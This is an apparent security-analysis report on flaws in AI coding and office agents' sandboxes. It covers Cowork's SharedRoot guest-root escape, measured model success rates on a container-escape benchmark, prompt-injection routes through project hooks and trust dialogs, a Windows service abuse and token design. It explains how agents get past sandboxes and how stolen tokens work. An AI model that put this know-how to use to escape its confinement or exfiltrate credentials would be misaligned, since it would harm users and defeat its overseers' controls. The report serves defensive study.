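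The flaw's OSV entry dates from 16 June, more than five weeks before Accomplish AI's disclosure. TechRadar's *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* therefore mistakenly calls the flaw a zero-day, a vulnerability that attackers can use before the software's maker knows about it. Ubuntu's *pedit COW kernel local privilege escalation vulnerability mitigations* reports that the danger to ordinary systems became widely known on 26 June, and that the flaw received a severity score of 7.8 out of 10 two days later. Ubuntu is a widely used version of Linux, and the list of affected systems includes its release 22.04, which Pluto Security had found inside Cowork's guest.

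Ubuntu also suggested stopping the vulnerable module from loading until a repaired kernel was ready. The machine can then no longer edit packets in this way, but an office agent's guest probably never needs to, so its maker could have closed this route without waiting for the kernel fix.

Ubuntu's security posts from the same season cover three other Linux flaws that let an ordinary user gain more rights. Researchers disclosed PinTheft on 19 May and described DirtyClone on 25 June, and Januscape became public on 6 July. With pedit COW, that makes four in seven weeks. Each has its own conditions, so a Cowork session may not have been able to use all four. Even so, the premise that a session user cannot become guest root seems to hold only between the discovery of one usable flaw and the next.

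### What the host shared with the guest

A guest that an attacker can occasionally take over is still tolerable if the host shares little with it. Anthropic said in May 2026 that Cowork's guest received the user's selected workspace and the .claude folder, and that "nothing else on the host is visible."

That held for an ordinary session user, but not for guest root in the version that Accomplish AI tested, which was presumably later than the one Anthropic was describing. SharedRoot shows that guest root could damage more on the Mac than the workspace, even though the hypervisor was not compromised. A reader of Anthropic's article would reasonably conclude otherwise, because it says that two of Cowork's six isolation mechanisms would survive guest root.

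Convenience is a plausible reason for sharing the whole disk. Users connect folders as tasks require them, and if the guest already has the disk, a small change inside the guest makes a new folder appear in the session. If each folder is shared separately, the host has to change what it exposes every time. But when the whole disk is shared, the limits on which parts a session can see are set inside the guest, where root can change them.

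The read-only and no-deletion modes for connected folders have the same weakness. When the host shares the entire disk read-write, only software inside the guest can enforce these modes. If a user connected an archive of old invoices as read-only, the mode protected the archive from a careless command but not from a process running as root in the guest.

Administrators' folder lists may have had the same gap. In its documentation for Claude Desktop with third-party model providers, Anthropic describes a setting that restricts which folders users may attach to a session. That setting limits a process with root inside the virtual machine only if the app also narrows what the host shares with the machine.

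Docker made a closely related mistake in its sandboxes for coding agents. When a folder was attached read-only at runtime, Docker enforced that restriction only inside the guest, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18171* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute. The host's own permission for the share had no access mode, so the folder remained writable by another path. MITRE's *CVE-2026-18171* (2026), the official record, lists versions 0.35.0 to 0.38.0 as affected on macOS, Linux and Windows, and credits Robbe Van Roey of Aikido Security with finding the flaw.

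Docker's flaw was easier to exploit than Cowork's, because ordinary code in the sandbox could write to the folder without becoming root. It also exposed much less, because the user had already chosen to share that folder and the flaw added only unauthorized write access. This helps explain its medium severity score of 5.7 out of 10. Cowork's flaw required an attacker to gain root in the guest first, but then gave access to everything the Mac user could open. Both flaws can be fixed by enforcing the folder and its access mode on the host's side of the share, where code in the guest cannot change them.

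Files can also cross the boundary by routes that narrow mounts do not protect. On 10 August, Docker fixed a separate flaw in the Docker Desktop command that copies files between containers and the host. Its notice calls it a "destination-escape flaw", meaning that copied files could end up outside the intended destination. A copying tool runs with the user's rights and handles files that a compromised agent may have prepared, so its maker has to confine it as carefully as the mounts.

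### Credentials stored as files

Cowork's own credentials stayed in the host's keychain, which encrypts its entries and controls which programs may read them. An attacker who copies the keychain file from the disk can do little with it without the means to unlock it.

Many other programs keep credentials in ordinary files in the user's home folder. SSH keys are usually stored there, as is the file of cloud credentials that Anthropic's phishing exercise targeted. These files were protected from code in the guest only because the guest could not access the folder. Once guest root could access the whole host disk, storing a secret on the host no longer kept it from the agent. A passphrase on an SSH key would still have helped, because such keys are encrypted too.

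An attacker who steals a key can use it from another computer to log in to any server that accepts it, even after the Cowork session is deleted. The attacker must first get the key out of the guest, past the egress allowlist.

Write access may also let an attacker run code on the host itself, where neither the guest nor its allowlist restricts it. Computers run some files in a user's account automatically, for instance when the user logs in or opens a program, and the attacker could alter one of those files. The researchers reported reading and writing files, so this is a realistic next step, but The Hacker News does not report that they took it.

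### The chance of reaching the host

The argument becomes clearer in symbols. Let C be the event that hostile code runs in the guest, R the event that this code gains guest root, and H the event that it reaches host files outside the connected folders. Then:

P(H) = P(C) × P(R | C) × P(H | R and C)

The vertical bar means "given", so P(R | C) is the chance of gaining guest root given that hostile code is already running. The equation covers only attacks that pass through guest root. A flaw in the app's file tools on the host or a compromised local MCP server would provide another route and add to the total.

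With the whole disk mounted, guest root always reaches the host's files, so the last factor is 1 and the chance of host access is P(C) × P(R | C). If hostile code runs in one session out of 1,000 and becomes guest root in one out of four of those sessions, that chance is 0.001 × 0.25, or 1 in 4,000 sessions.

If the host shared only the connected folders, an attacker with root in the guest would also need a flaw in the hypervisor or the folder-sharing software. If attackers had such a flaw in 1 of 100 cases, the chance of host access would fall to 1 in 400,000. These inputs are invented, but the last factor alone makes the second result a hundred times smaller than the first, whatever the other two factors are.

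The middle factor has two parts of its own. An unrepaired kernel flaw has to exist in the guest at that moment, and the hostile code has to exploit it successfully:

P(R | C) = P(open flaw) × P(successful exploit | open flaw)

The first part depends on how quickly the maker updates the guest. If a Cowork session could have used only one of that season's four Linux flaws, the rate is one usable flaw every 49 days. If such flaws arrive at random and each stays open in the guest for t days after a working exploit appears, the chance that at least one is open on a given day is 1 − e^(−t/49). That is about 25% with a 14-day delay and about 6% with a 3-day delay. The calculation leaves out flaws that attackers know about but Linux developers do not.

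### How well models exploit a known flaw

An attacker used to need considerable skill to turn a kernel flaw into guest root, but models can now supply much of that skill. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, first published in March 2026) measures how much with a benchmark called SandboxEscapeBench. The team comes from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI.

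The benchmark has 18 tasks. In each one, the model works in a container inside a virtual machine, and the researchers have built in a weakness of a known type. The model succeeds if it retrieves a secret text from a file in the virtual machine, outside the container. The virtual machine protects the researchers' own computers, and attacks on the hypervisor are outside the test's scope.

Four tasks concern the software that manages groups of containers, eight the software that starts and configures a container, and six the kernel. An expert graded the tasks from 1 to 5 by how long a security professional would need, and the two easiest grades mean less than half an hour. The model is told to escape but not which weakness is present, and it cannot search the web. Each of the original models made five attempts at each task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (small pieces of text) per attempt.

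The large models did well on the two easiest grades, which include containers with a writable mount of host files. This is worryingly close to the access that root had inside Cowork's virtual machine. On grade 3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of attempts, and neither solved anything on grades 4 and 5. Many attempts cost about a dollar.

The researchers then tested newer models because the results had changed so much within two months. They raised the limit to 100 million tokens per attempt. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, solved every task in at least one of five attempts.

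| Model | Token limit per attempt | Successful attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 18% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 49% |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | about 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | about 66% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | about 67% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | about 84% |

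The approximate rates are calculated from the numbers of failed attempts that Marchand and colleagues report, assuming each newer model made all 90 attempts. They allow a fairer comparison than the researchers' own, which is between 56% for Opus 4.5 (elsewhere they give 49%) and 100% for Mythos Preview. The 56% is the share of single attempts that succeeded, while the 100% counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. Mythos Preview also had a token limit forty times as high. The improvement is still large, and it would probably be larger if the models had not kept breaking their own test environment. All 14 of Mythos Preview's failed attempts involved a sandbox that had stopped responding.

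The researchers count such crashes as failures because a crash in real use would attract attention and stop the agent from acting. A crash may be less of an obstacle to an attack in Cowork's current desktop design, because the agent loop runs on the host and would survive it. A compromised agent could in principle try again once the virtual machine recovered.

In most of the tasks the model starts as root inside its container, while a Cowork session starts in a weaker position, as an ordinary user. But the kernel tasks include flaws that corrupt cached files, the same family as pedit COW. Nobody monitors the model during the test, and on a company computer the host's security software can't see the commands inside Cowork's guest either. The models were also told to escape, whereas an agent in ordinary use would try to escape only if a hostile instruction told it to or if it decided to by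 itself.

Every task in the benchmark contains a documented weakness, so the benchmark estimates the chance that an exploit succeeds when a flaw is open, but not how often a flaw is open. Mythos Preview already has a high chance of success, and Anthropic has since released several newer Mythos models. If an attacker can use a model that strong, the middle factor in the equation depends mostly on how promptly the maker updates the guest.

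A publicly known flaw can also be easier for a model to exploit. When the researchers told Opus 4.5 which weakness was present, its success rate on hard tasks roughly doubled, although the same hint made little difference to GPT-5 at larger token budgets. Refusals offered little protection, since the Claude models almost never refused and GPT-5.2 refused only four of the 18 tasks in its first response. GPT-5.2 also stopped before its token limit in 92% of its failed attempts, so its low score may partly reflect stopping early.

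Models also looked for routes that the researchers had not intended. They found four during development, two of which used default login credentials left in the virtual machine. Because an agent may reach a file by a route that the designer did not anticipate, blocking a list of routes protects the file less than never sharing it with the virtual machine.

Marchand and colleagues cite advice from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that a hypervisor should be the minimum, with further isolation inside it to remove unnecessary privileges. Cowork nominally had both layers. Following the advice protects the host's files only if the host has not shared them with the guest.

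### Repairs

Accomplish AI recommended several changes to the guest and to the mount, and The Hacker News lists them. With the kernel update, they differ in how much protection they would leave against the next flaw:

| Change | Effect on SharedRoot | What would remain possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Update the guest's kernel | Removes the flaw | The same attack with the next kernel flaw |
| Stop ordinary users from creating user namespaces | Withholds the rights that the vulnerable code requires | Kernel flaws that need no such rights |
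| Stop the kernel from loading modules automatically | Keeps the vulnerable module out of use | Flaws in code that the kernel has already loaded |
| Tighten the filter on system calls | Can block the requests on which the attack depended | Flaws that permitted calls can reach |
| Protect the guest's session service from tampering | Makes it harder to gain root through that service | Other ways to gain root |
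| Share only the connected folders | Leaves guest root no other host files to open | Damage to those folders, or an attack on the hypervisor |
| Share the disk read-only | Prevents changes to the host's files | Reading every file the user can read |

Any one of the first three would have stopped the chain as the researchers ran it, and so would the filter if Anthropic had made it strict enough. The protection for the session service is harder to judge, because a flaw that alters files in the kernel's memory may bypass settings that make those files read-only on disk.

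Mounting the host disk read-only would have prevented an attacker from altering host files, but it would have left credentials such as SSH keys exposed, because an attacker only needs to read them. Accomplish AI presents a read-only mount as the minimum alternative to sharing only the connected folders, and suggests that either would leave guest root with nothing to use, but this is true only of the narrower sharing.

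Some of the changes have drawbacks. Programs such as bubblewrap, which Cowork's guest probably uses to confine its processes, often rely on user namespaces, so switching those off without checking could disable one inner protection in order to add another. Sharing only the connected folders avoids this problem, although it may make connecting a folder during a session more cumbersome.

The Next Web writes that people who run Cowork locally remain exposed unless they harden their configurations in these ways. Most users could not do that even if they knew how, because the app rebuilds the virtual machine when it detects a changed disk, so changes to the guest have to come from Anthropic. Users can, however, control what their own account contains. Someone running Cowork under a separate Mac account with no keys or private documents would have lost much less to SharedRoot, because guest root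 had only the logged-in user's rights on the host.

### Whether the fault was Cowork's

Anthropic closed Accomplish AI's report as "informative", a label companies give to reports they find useful but do not accept as a vulnerability in their product. Mynavi News' *Anthropicの「Claude Cowork」、サンドボックスを突破しMacの機密情報にアクセス可能* (2026) gives two reasons: SharedRoot depended on a flaw in Linux, not in Cowork, and adopting the Linux fix would resolve it. On that reasoning, a narrower mount would be defence in depth, an extra layer behind a barrier that updating the kernel would restore.

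The position has some merit. The kernel fix does stop the chain that Accomplish AI reported, and a company that ships Linux inside its product cannot treat every Linux flaw as its own design error. According to SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026), Anthropic rejected the company Armadin's earlier report about Cowork on Windows because, it said, the attacker must already be able to run code on the host. That objection would have been weaker here because SharedRoot started inside the guest.

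Yomtov argues that pedit COW is one of many similar flaws that regularly appear in the part of Linux that controls network traffic, so fixing one leaves the rest of the chain usable with the next one. He says a design like this is "structurally one bug behind, all the time," and that faster patching is not the solution.

That last claim goes too far, since cutting the delay from 14 days to 3 in the example above removes about three quarters of the exposure. But the researchers have the stronger case on the design, mainly because of Anthropic's own explanation of Cowork. Anthropic kept the protections inside the guest minimal because it expected the outer ones to hold even if an attacker gained root in the guest. With the whole disk mounted, only those minimal protections separated a session from the user's other files. Mounting less of the disk would have restored the arrangement Anthropic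 described in May, and it would also limit the damage from undiscovered kernel flaws.

The number of people affected is uncertain. Several reports give a figure of 500,000 Mac users, which Techzine attributes to Accomplish AI as an estimate of how many ran Cowork locally and were potentially vulnerable. The OECD's *Claude Cowork AI Escapes Sandbox, Exposes Sensitive Mac Files* (2026), a monitoring entry with an AI-generated summary, repeats the figure as fact. The estimate is not a count of victims, because an attacker would still have had to get hostile code running in each person's session.

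The reports conflict on whether Anthropic fixed the problem, sometimes within a single article. The Hacker News refers to the time before a patch, then says Anthropic closed the report without a fix. The OECD entry says Anthropic addressed the issue, and TechRadar calls it partially mitigated. Most of the confusion probably comes from the change that made cloud sessions the default. SharedRoot does not apply to cloud sessions because they do not run in a virtual machine on the user's Mac, but the new default did not fix the flaw for people who kept working locally.

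Mynavi News reports that the attack affects only macOS. Some organizations and some older tasks can still use local sessions there. An administrator who allows them should ask Anthropic whether the guest's kernel includes the fix for CVE-2026-46331 and whether the host still shares its whole disk. The fix blocks the route that Accomplish AI used, but only sharing less of the disk protects the other files on the Mac from the next kernel flaw.

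## Programs outside the sandbox that trust the wrong caller or file

SharedRoot needed a flaw in the guest's kernel. In other failures, the sandbox works as designed, but a more privileged program outside it accepts a file, a setting or a command without checking where it came from.

The misplaced trust can take three forms. A program on the host may act on something that sandboxed code left behind. The agent's own software may act on a stranger's project files before the user has agreed to trust them. The software that controls the sandbox may accept commands from another program on the host, making the sandbox the target.

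### Files that sandboxed code leaves for the host

A coding agent needs write access to the project folder, but that folder also holds files that control other software. Claude Code keeps a project's settings there, and these can include hooks, which run on the host. Sandboxed code that can change the settings can therefore choose a command that later runs outside the sandbox.

Claude Code's Linux sandbox was supposed to prevent this by making the settings files read-only. But according to OSV's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026), the sandbox did not protect the main settings file if it was missing when Claude Code started, so code inside the sandbox could create it. Claude Code would then run the new file's hooks with the user's full rights the next time it started. Version 2.1.2 fixed the flaw, which has a severity score of 7.7 out of 10.

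The file was usually missing. Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber, of the security company Cymulate, point out in *The Race to Ship AI Tools Left Security Behind. Part 1* that it appears only when a user sets up project-level settings, so most projects had no protection. They found the flaw and reported it on 5 January 2026, and Anthropic deployed a fix on 21 January. Their main recommendation was to make the file's location read-only whether or not the file exists.

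An attacker still needed to run code in the sandbox, and the user had to start Claude Code again in the same project. These conditions offer little protection, because the sandbox exists to contain code that may be hostile and programmers often return to the same project.

A later flaw involved worktrees, which are extra working copies of a project made with Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-55607* (2026), Claude Code let a worktree have the name Git reserves for its own data, and let the agent move to worktrees outside the sandbox. An attacker could exploit this to overwrite files in the user's home folder, including one that the command shell runs automatically. For the attack to work reliably, the user had to download a malicious project containing a prompt injection and run Claude Code on it.

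This flaw affected versions from 2.1.38 until it was fixed in 2.1.163, so it appeared after Anthropic had fixed the settings file. The check on the worktree's name and location failed. A sound fix would reject the reserved name and confirm the worktree's actual location before Git does anything there.

Both flaws concern Claude Code's process sandbox, but a virtual machine has a similar problem because it also returns files to the host. Hostile code in a Cowork session could add a harmful macro to the invoice spreadsheet. When the accountant opened the spreadsheet in an ordinary office program, the macro would run outside the virtual machine unless the program's own protections blocked it.

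An attack can work through planted text alone, without any code. Anthropic warns that an injected instruction can survive in Claude's memory, in the saved state of scheduled tasks or in CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that the agent rereads at every start. Making these places read-only is harder because the agent is supposed to update some of them, and Anthropic expects classifiers will have to inspect them when a session begins.

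Criminals already use hooks to keep their code running on developers' machines. Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) cites three malicious JavaScript packages that installed Claude Code hooks, which ran whenever a developer reopened an affected project. These packages are not evidence that anyone has broken out of Claude Code's sandbox to plant a hook.

### The same pattern in Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI

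Other makers' coding agents have failed in the same way. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, July 2026) reports seven findings from the security company Pillar about Cursor (a code editor with a built-in agent), OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent did not have to attack the sandbox itself.

| Product | What went wrong | Status given by Pillar |
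| --- | --- | --- |
| Cursor | A Python extension on the host ran a program file that the agent could change | Fixed |
| Cursor | Rules for protecting Git's data recognised it only under its usual name | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | The host ran hooks from a settings file in the project | Fixed in 3.0.0 (CVE-2026-48124) |
| Codex | A list of safe commands checked the command's name but not its options | Fixed in 0.95.0, with a bounty |
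| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | The agent could give orders to Docker's background service on the host | Fixed |
| Antigravity | The host later ran a task that the agent had written into the project's settings | Google lowered the severity |
| Antigravity | The sandbox allowed everything that its rules did not specifically forbid | Google lowered the severity |

The hook settings that Cursor wrongly trusted were in `.claude`, Claude Code's settings folder. Cursor presumably reads this folder so that a project works with both products. A software maker therefore has to protect every settings file its product acts on, including those that belong to a competitor's product.

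The Codex finding shows why it is difficult to write a list of safe commands. A Git command that normally only displays information can also write files or start other programs, depending on its options and the project's settings, so a proper check must examine the whole command and its possible effects.

The agent needed no file to get around the sandbox through Docker. Docker's background service has wide access to the host, so a sandboxed agent that can contact it can use it to do things the sandbox forbids. The remedy is to block the agent's access to such services unless the task requires them. Only the last finding in the table, the permissive Antigravity sandbox, is a plain weakness in the sandbox's own rules.

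It is unclear how complete the repairs are. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* reports that three vendors have patched, but it counts only three vendors in total, including Google, which it says did not patch its two Antigravity findings. Pillar gives a single advisory for the Docker problem in three products, which does not establish that Gemini CLI was repaired.

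Google judged the Antigravity flaws hard to exploit because the attacker must trick the user or get them to trust a project with hidden instructions. That may be a fair estimate of one attack's chances, but programmers routinely open unfamiliar projects, and protecting against hostile content in them is a large part of a sandbox's purpose.

Kalendarov and colleagues had found related problems in Gemini CLI and Codex earlier in the year. Gemini CLI let sandboxed code change the user's general settings, which apply to every project. Codex protected its project settings folder only if the folder already existed, which is almost the same mistake as in Claude Code. By 7 April, 90 days after the report, Google had neither fixed the Gemini CLI flaws nor said whether it accepted them.

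OpenAI closed the Codex report without a fix because it considered prompt injection out of scope and said that changes to the settings file required the user's approval. The researchers replied that prompt injection was only the means of delivery, and that their demonstration had created the file without an approval prompt. Their argument on the first point is stronger, because a sandbox is needed for cases where someone has already fooled the model. The two sides still disagree about whether Codex required approval, and later versions may behave differently.

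Pillar and Cymulate sell products that defend against or simulate such attacks, so they have a commercial reason to stress the danger. But the makers' fixes, advisories and bounties confirm that several of these flaws were real.

### Project files that take effect before the user agrees

When a programmer opens an unfamiliar project, Claude Code asks whether they trust the folder. The question is useful only if nothing in the folder takes effect before they answer.

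Anthropic describes three reports in which Claude Code processed input from a project folder too early. In the most direct case, a developer downloaded a project to review a proposed change, and the project included a settings file with a hook containing an attacker's command. Claude Code read the settings during startup and ran the command before asking whether the developer trusted the folder.

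Each repair made Claude Code wait until the user has accepted the folder before reading and acting on a project's configuration. Anthropic advises other developers to be as cautious about opening a project, loading its settings and receiving connections from the same computer as they are about requests from the internet, because all of these can happen before the user has agreed to anything.

Anthropic does not say which public advisories belong to its three reports, but several describe flaws of this type. MITRE's *CVE-2025-65099* (2025) concerns plugins for Yarn, a tool that installs JavaScript packages. On computers with Yarn 3.0 or later, Claude Code could run a project's plugins before the user accepted the trust dialog. Version 1.0.39 fixed this. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025) describes another flaw that let project code run too early, fixed in version 1.0.111.

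The fullest public account is *Caught in the Hook*, by Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), researchers at the security company Check Point. It also describes three flaws, though not quite the same three. In the first, the hook ran without any further request after the user had accepted the dialog, even though the dialog said that Claude Code might execute files "with your permission". Anthropic responded with a clearer warning.

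The second flaw they found was worse. A project can list MCP servers for Claude Code to start on the user's computer, and its settings could mark those servers as already approved. The researchers used this to run a command before the user had answered the trust dialog. Anthropic fixed the flaw 19 days after the report by requiring the user's consent regardless of the project's settings.

The third flaw exposed the user's API key, a credential for using Anthropic's models through other software, without running any of the project's code. A project setting could change the address where Claude Code sent its model requests. Claude Code contacted that address before the user had answered the trust question, and every request included the key. With a stolen key, an attacker could spend the victim's money and reach files that the victim's team had stored with Anthropic. The fix came 61 days after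 the report and delays all such requests until the user accepts the folder.

These repairs put events in the right order, but the user can still choose to trust an unsafe project. In August 2026, Datadog Security Labs examined what can run after the user trusts a project and before they type a first request. Codex asks for a second review of hooks and skips any hook whose definition has changed since the user approved it. That review does not cover the contents of scripts that a hook refers to, and a project's MCP server could start without it. Project settings could determine which program ran when Claude Code gathered information from Git. Neither route required the model to reply or the user to approve a command.

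The user had agreed to trust the folder in both tests, so neither test bypassed the trust dialog. The tests show that trusting a project amounts to agreeing to run its code. Datadog recommends opening unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment without sensitive credentials, which would also limit the damage from a flaw in the dialog.

Datadog cites a campaign, described by Microsoft, in which fake recruiters persuaded developers to download and trust malicious projects. Someone who believes a job depends on opening the project will probably trust it, however clear the warning is.

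### Commands and changes from software already on the host

Armadin's attack on Cowork for Windows runs in the opposite direction. It starts with the attacker's code already running on the host and ends with root and open network access inside the virtual machine. Although SiliconANGLE's headline calls it a full sandbox escape, the attack escapes only the restrictions on a session inside the virtual machine and does not get from the virtual machine to the host.

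Cowork on Windows uses a background service to pass commands to the virtual machine. Before accepting a command, the service checked that the program contacting it had Anthropic's digital signature. Armadin could not forge the signature, but it ran its own code inside a genuine Anthropic program, which passed the check. A signature identifies who made a program's file, but it doesn't guarantee that all the code running inside the program came from that maker.

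The service then failed to check two parts of the command, so a caller could choose which guest user would run it, including root, and could replace the egress allowlist for that command. By doing both in one request, Armadin ran a command as root and sent the guest's password file to an outside server. The service also relied on each caller to stay within its own session.

To fix this, the service should determine the guest user and network rules from its own record of the session, regardless of what the caller requests. The signed program should also load its components only from places where other software cannot plant substitutes. SiliconANGLE does not report that Anthropic has made either change. Armadin advises companies to remove Claude Desktop if they do not need Cowork, and otherwise to restrict which programs can run and watch for unexpected components in the signed program.

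On the Mac, software on the host could change the virtual machine. Cowork starts the machine from an image, a file that contains its operating system and programs. According to AHA!'s *CVE-2026-7574* (2026), an advisory from the group Austin Hackers Anonymous, the app verified the compressed image when downloading it. Before starting the machine, however, it checked only whether the image was present and whether a separate version marker had the expected value.

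Any program running under the user's account could therefore alter the image, and Cowork would start the altered version. The attacker's software would run in the guest after every restart, with access to the host folders mounted there, until an app update replaced the image. NVD's *CVE-2026-7574 Detail* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists Claude Desktop versions 1.1348.0 to 1.2278.0 as confirmed to be affected. AHA! estimates the severity at 8.7 out of 10, and NVD has not published its own score.

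The most direct fix is to check the image's cryptographic hash against the expected value before every start. AHA! also suggests signed images, a read-only system disk, and storage that ordinary programs cannot write to. The group says it told Anthropic about the flaw on 3 May and received no response before publishing it in June.

AHA!'s result conflicts with *A Review of Claude Cowork Virtualization*, in which the app detected a changed disk and rebuilt the virtual machine. AHA! tested version 1.1617.0 on 13 April, and the altered disk image started normally, without an error or a new download. The two tests may have used different versions or changed the disk in different ways. A company should not rely on the app to detect tampering.

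### Anthropic's reply to Armadin

Armadin reported its attack on 20 March and published it on 1 July. According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic rejected the report on 24 March because the attack requires code already running on the host.

The reply is right that the virtual machine is meant to protect the host from a compromised agent. The virtual machine cannot fully protect itself from the computer that runs it. An attacker who can run code in the user's account can already read the invoices, and usually the user's SSH keys, so they don't need Armadin's attack if they only want the user's files. Gaining root inside the guest does not give the attacker administrator rights on Windows.

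But the need for local access cannot be the only test, because Anthropic has fixed a flaw that required it. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-44470* (2026) describes a flaw in the same Windows service, which ran with the operating system's highest privileges. The service created files in a folder without checking whether the folder was genuine or redirected to another location. A user without administrator rights could exploit this to gain more control over the computer. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 1.3834.0.

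A better distinction is what the attacker gains. The flaw in INCIBE's entry gave the attacker extra authority over the host, while Armadin's attack gave extra authority only inside the guest. That can justify a lower priority for Armadin's report, but the attacker still gains something. Armadin confirmed its attack on version 1.9255.2.0, a much higher version number, so the fix for the other flaw evidently did not stop it.

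The attacker mainly gains concealment, because the company's security software can't monitor commands that run in the guest. From there, an attacker could search the mounted folders and send files out, since the same flaw removes the network restrictions. Security software can still detect code being injected into the signed program, which happens on the host, but the company would have much less to investigate after that step.

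An attacker who altered the image on a Mac could also regain access after a cleanup. If a security team removed the original malware from the host but did not inspect Cowork's image, the attacker's software would run again the next time the virtual machine started. In a version with the whole-disk mount that SharedRoot used, that software could then reach the user's other files again.

Armadin's attack requires code running on the host, which is also easier to achieve than it may sound, because a malicious or compromised local MCP server would already be running there. An administrator's approval of such a server for one task should not also let it run commands as root in the virtual machine.

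Anthropic's reply is therefore reasonable in judging the attack less serious than an escape to the host, but it is a weak reason to leave the service unchanged. The service already controls which programs may send it commands. Having it also control which guest user each command runs as and which network destinations the command can reach would be a modest change, and it would make it harder for malware on the host to hide in the virtual machine.

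## What a short-lived, session-scoped token limits

Code in a Cowork sandbox needs some credential because Cowork has to call Anthropic's servers. An attacker who takes over the sandbox can probably get that credential too. What the attacker can do with the stolen token depends on five properties. Makers often describe such tokens as "short-lived" or "ephemeral", which covers only one of the five, how long the token lasts.

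### Five properties of a token

| Property | What it determines | Example for the invoice task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | When services stop accepting the token | Four hours after issue |
| Scope | Which actions and data it permits | Reading suppliers' messages, but not sending or deleting |
| Audience | Which service accepts it | The mail service, but not file storage |
| Binding | Which session or cryptographic key it belongs to | This session only |
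| Separate revocation | Whether someone can cancel it early without cancelling the user's own access | The agent loses access while the user stays signed in |

A token can have any of these properties without the others. A token that expires in ten minutes may still let its holder delete a whole mailbox, and a read-only token may last a year.

A short lifetime helps most when an attacker finds a token long after it was issued. Programs sometimes write tokens into logs or crash reports by mistake, and someone who finds one there a week later cannot use it if it expired the same day. Static API keys, like the one that Check Point's researchers could extract from Claude Code, typically keep working until someone cancels them.

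Revoking a token may not end access immediately. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) says a service can check a token by examining its contents or by asking the server that issued it. A service that only examines the contents may keep accepting a revoked token until it expires, unless the issuer notifies it of the revocation. The proposal therefore requires a service that receives this notice to stop relying on any earlier decision to allow access.

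### Bearer tokens and proof of possession

The typical OAuth token is a bearer token, which works for anyone who holds a copy. The service checks that the token is genuine and current, but not who sent it. A sender-constrained token works only if the sender also proves that they hold a particular key.

Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, set out one standard way to do this:

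1. The client, the program that will use the token, creates two matching keys. It keeps the private key secret and can show the public key to anyone.
2. The client asks for a token and includes a proof signed with the private key. The authorization server ties the new token to the public key.
3. With every later request, the client sends the token and a fresh proof. The signature covers the request's address and type, the time, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the token.
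4. The service refuses the request unless the key and the fingerprint in the proof match the token.

A thief who copies only the token cannot use it, because they cannot sign a proof. A thief who also copies a proof can resend it, but only to the same address and only during the few seconds or minutes in which the service accepts it. The service can also reject proof identifiers it has already seen. If it doesn't, the thief might reuse the proof with a different request body, because the signature does not cover the body.

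DPoP also protects against a dishonest service that receives a token and tries to use it at another service. Restricting the token's audience would prevent such reuse too, but Fett and colleagues report that many organizations have found this too cumbersome.

DPoP's protection depends on where the private key is stored. If the key were an ordinary file in the sandbox, an attacker with guest root could copy it along with the token, and DPoP would give no protection. A protected store that signs proofs without releasing the key would prevent the copying. But while the session ran, the attacker could still request signatures and even collect future-dated proofs to use from another computer.

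A service can defeat such stockpiling of proofs by requiring each proof to contain an unpredictable value it recently chose. If the service doesn't do this, Fett and colleagues recommend short-lived access tokens, because each proof contains the fingerprint of one token and nobody can prepare proofs for a token that doesn't exist yet.

### What Anthropic has published about Cowork's tokens

For cloud sessions, Anthropic states that the sandbox holds only "session-scoped tokens that expire within hours." For local sessions, it says that the virtual machine gets a reduced token for each session, which can be revoked independently of the user's own.

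These statements describe two different designs. Anthropic does not say when the local token expires or whether anyone can revoke the cloud token separately. The term "session-scoped" is also ambiguous, since it may mean only that a token belongs to one session, regardless of how much it permits there. Anthropic has not disclosed exactly how long the tokens last, what actions they permit, which services accept them, whether they are bearer tokens, how sessions renew them or how quickly revocation takes effect. Outsiders therefore can't work out how much damage a stolen Cowork token could do.

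The reduced local token presumably limits only the code in the virtual machine. The agent loop now runs on the host, where it may use other credentials.

Anthropic's engineers chose not to rely on narrow scope alone in another product, Claude Managed Agents, which runs long tasks on Anthropic's servers. The service originally kept credentials in the same container as the code that Claude generated. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, a prompt injection only had to convince Claude to read its own environment to expose the tokens. An attacker could then use them to start new, unrestricted sessions and give them work. The engineers moved the tokens out of the sandbox's reach rather than rely on the obvious fix of narrowing their scope, because that fix assumes something about what Claude can't do with a limited token, and Claude keeps getting smarter.

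The objection is strongest where the permitted actions are hard to judge. An agent that can edit a settings file may also be able to run code on the host through that file, as with Claude Code's hooks. The objection is weaker where the service refuses an action. Even a very capable model cannot send mail with a token that the service accepts only for reading, unless the service has a flaw.

Cowork's cloud sandbox keeps connector credentials out, but it holds a session token alongside the agent loop and the generated code. Cowork therefore relies on narrow scoping to limit what that token can do, an approach Anthropic was reluctant to trust in Managed Agents.

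### How much a stolen token can expose

A simple upper limit shows how lifetime and scope work together. Let N be the number of records the token permits its holder to read, r the number they can read per second, and T the time in seconds until the token expires or someone revokes it, whichever comes first. The number of records exposed, D, is then at most:

D ≤ min(N, r × T)

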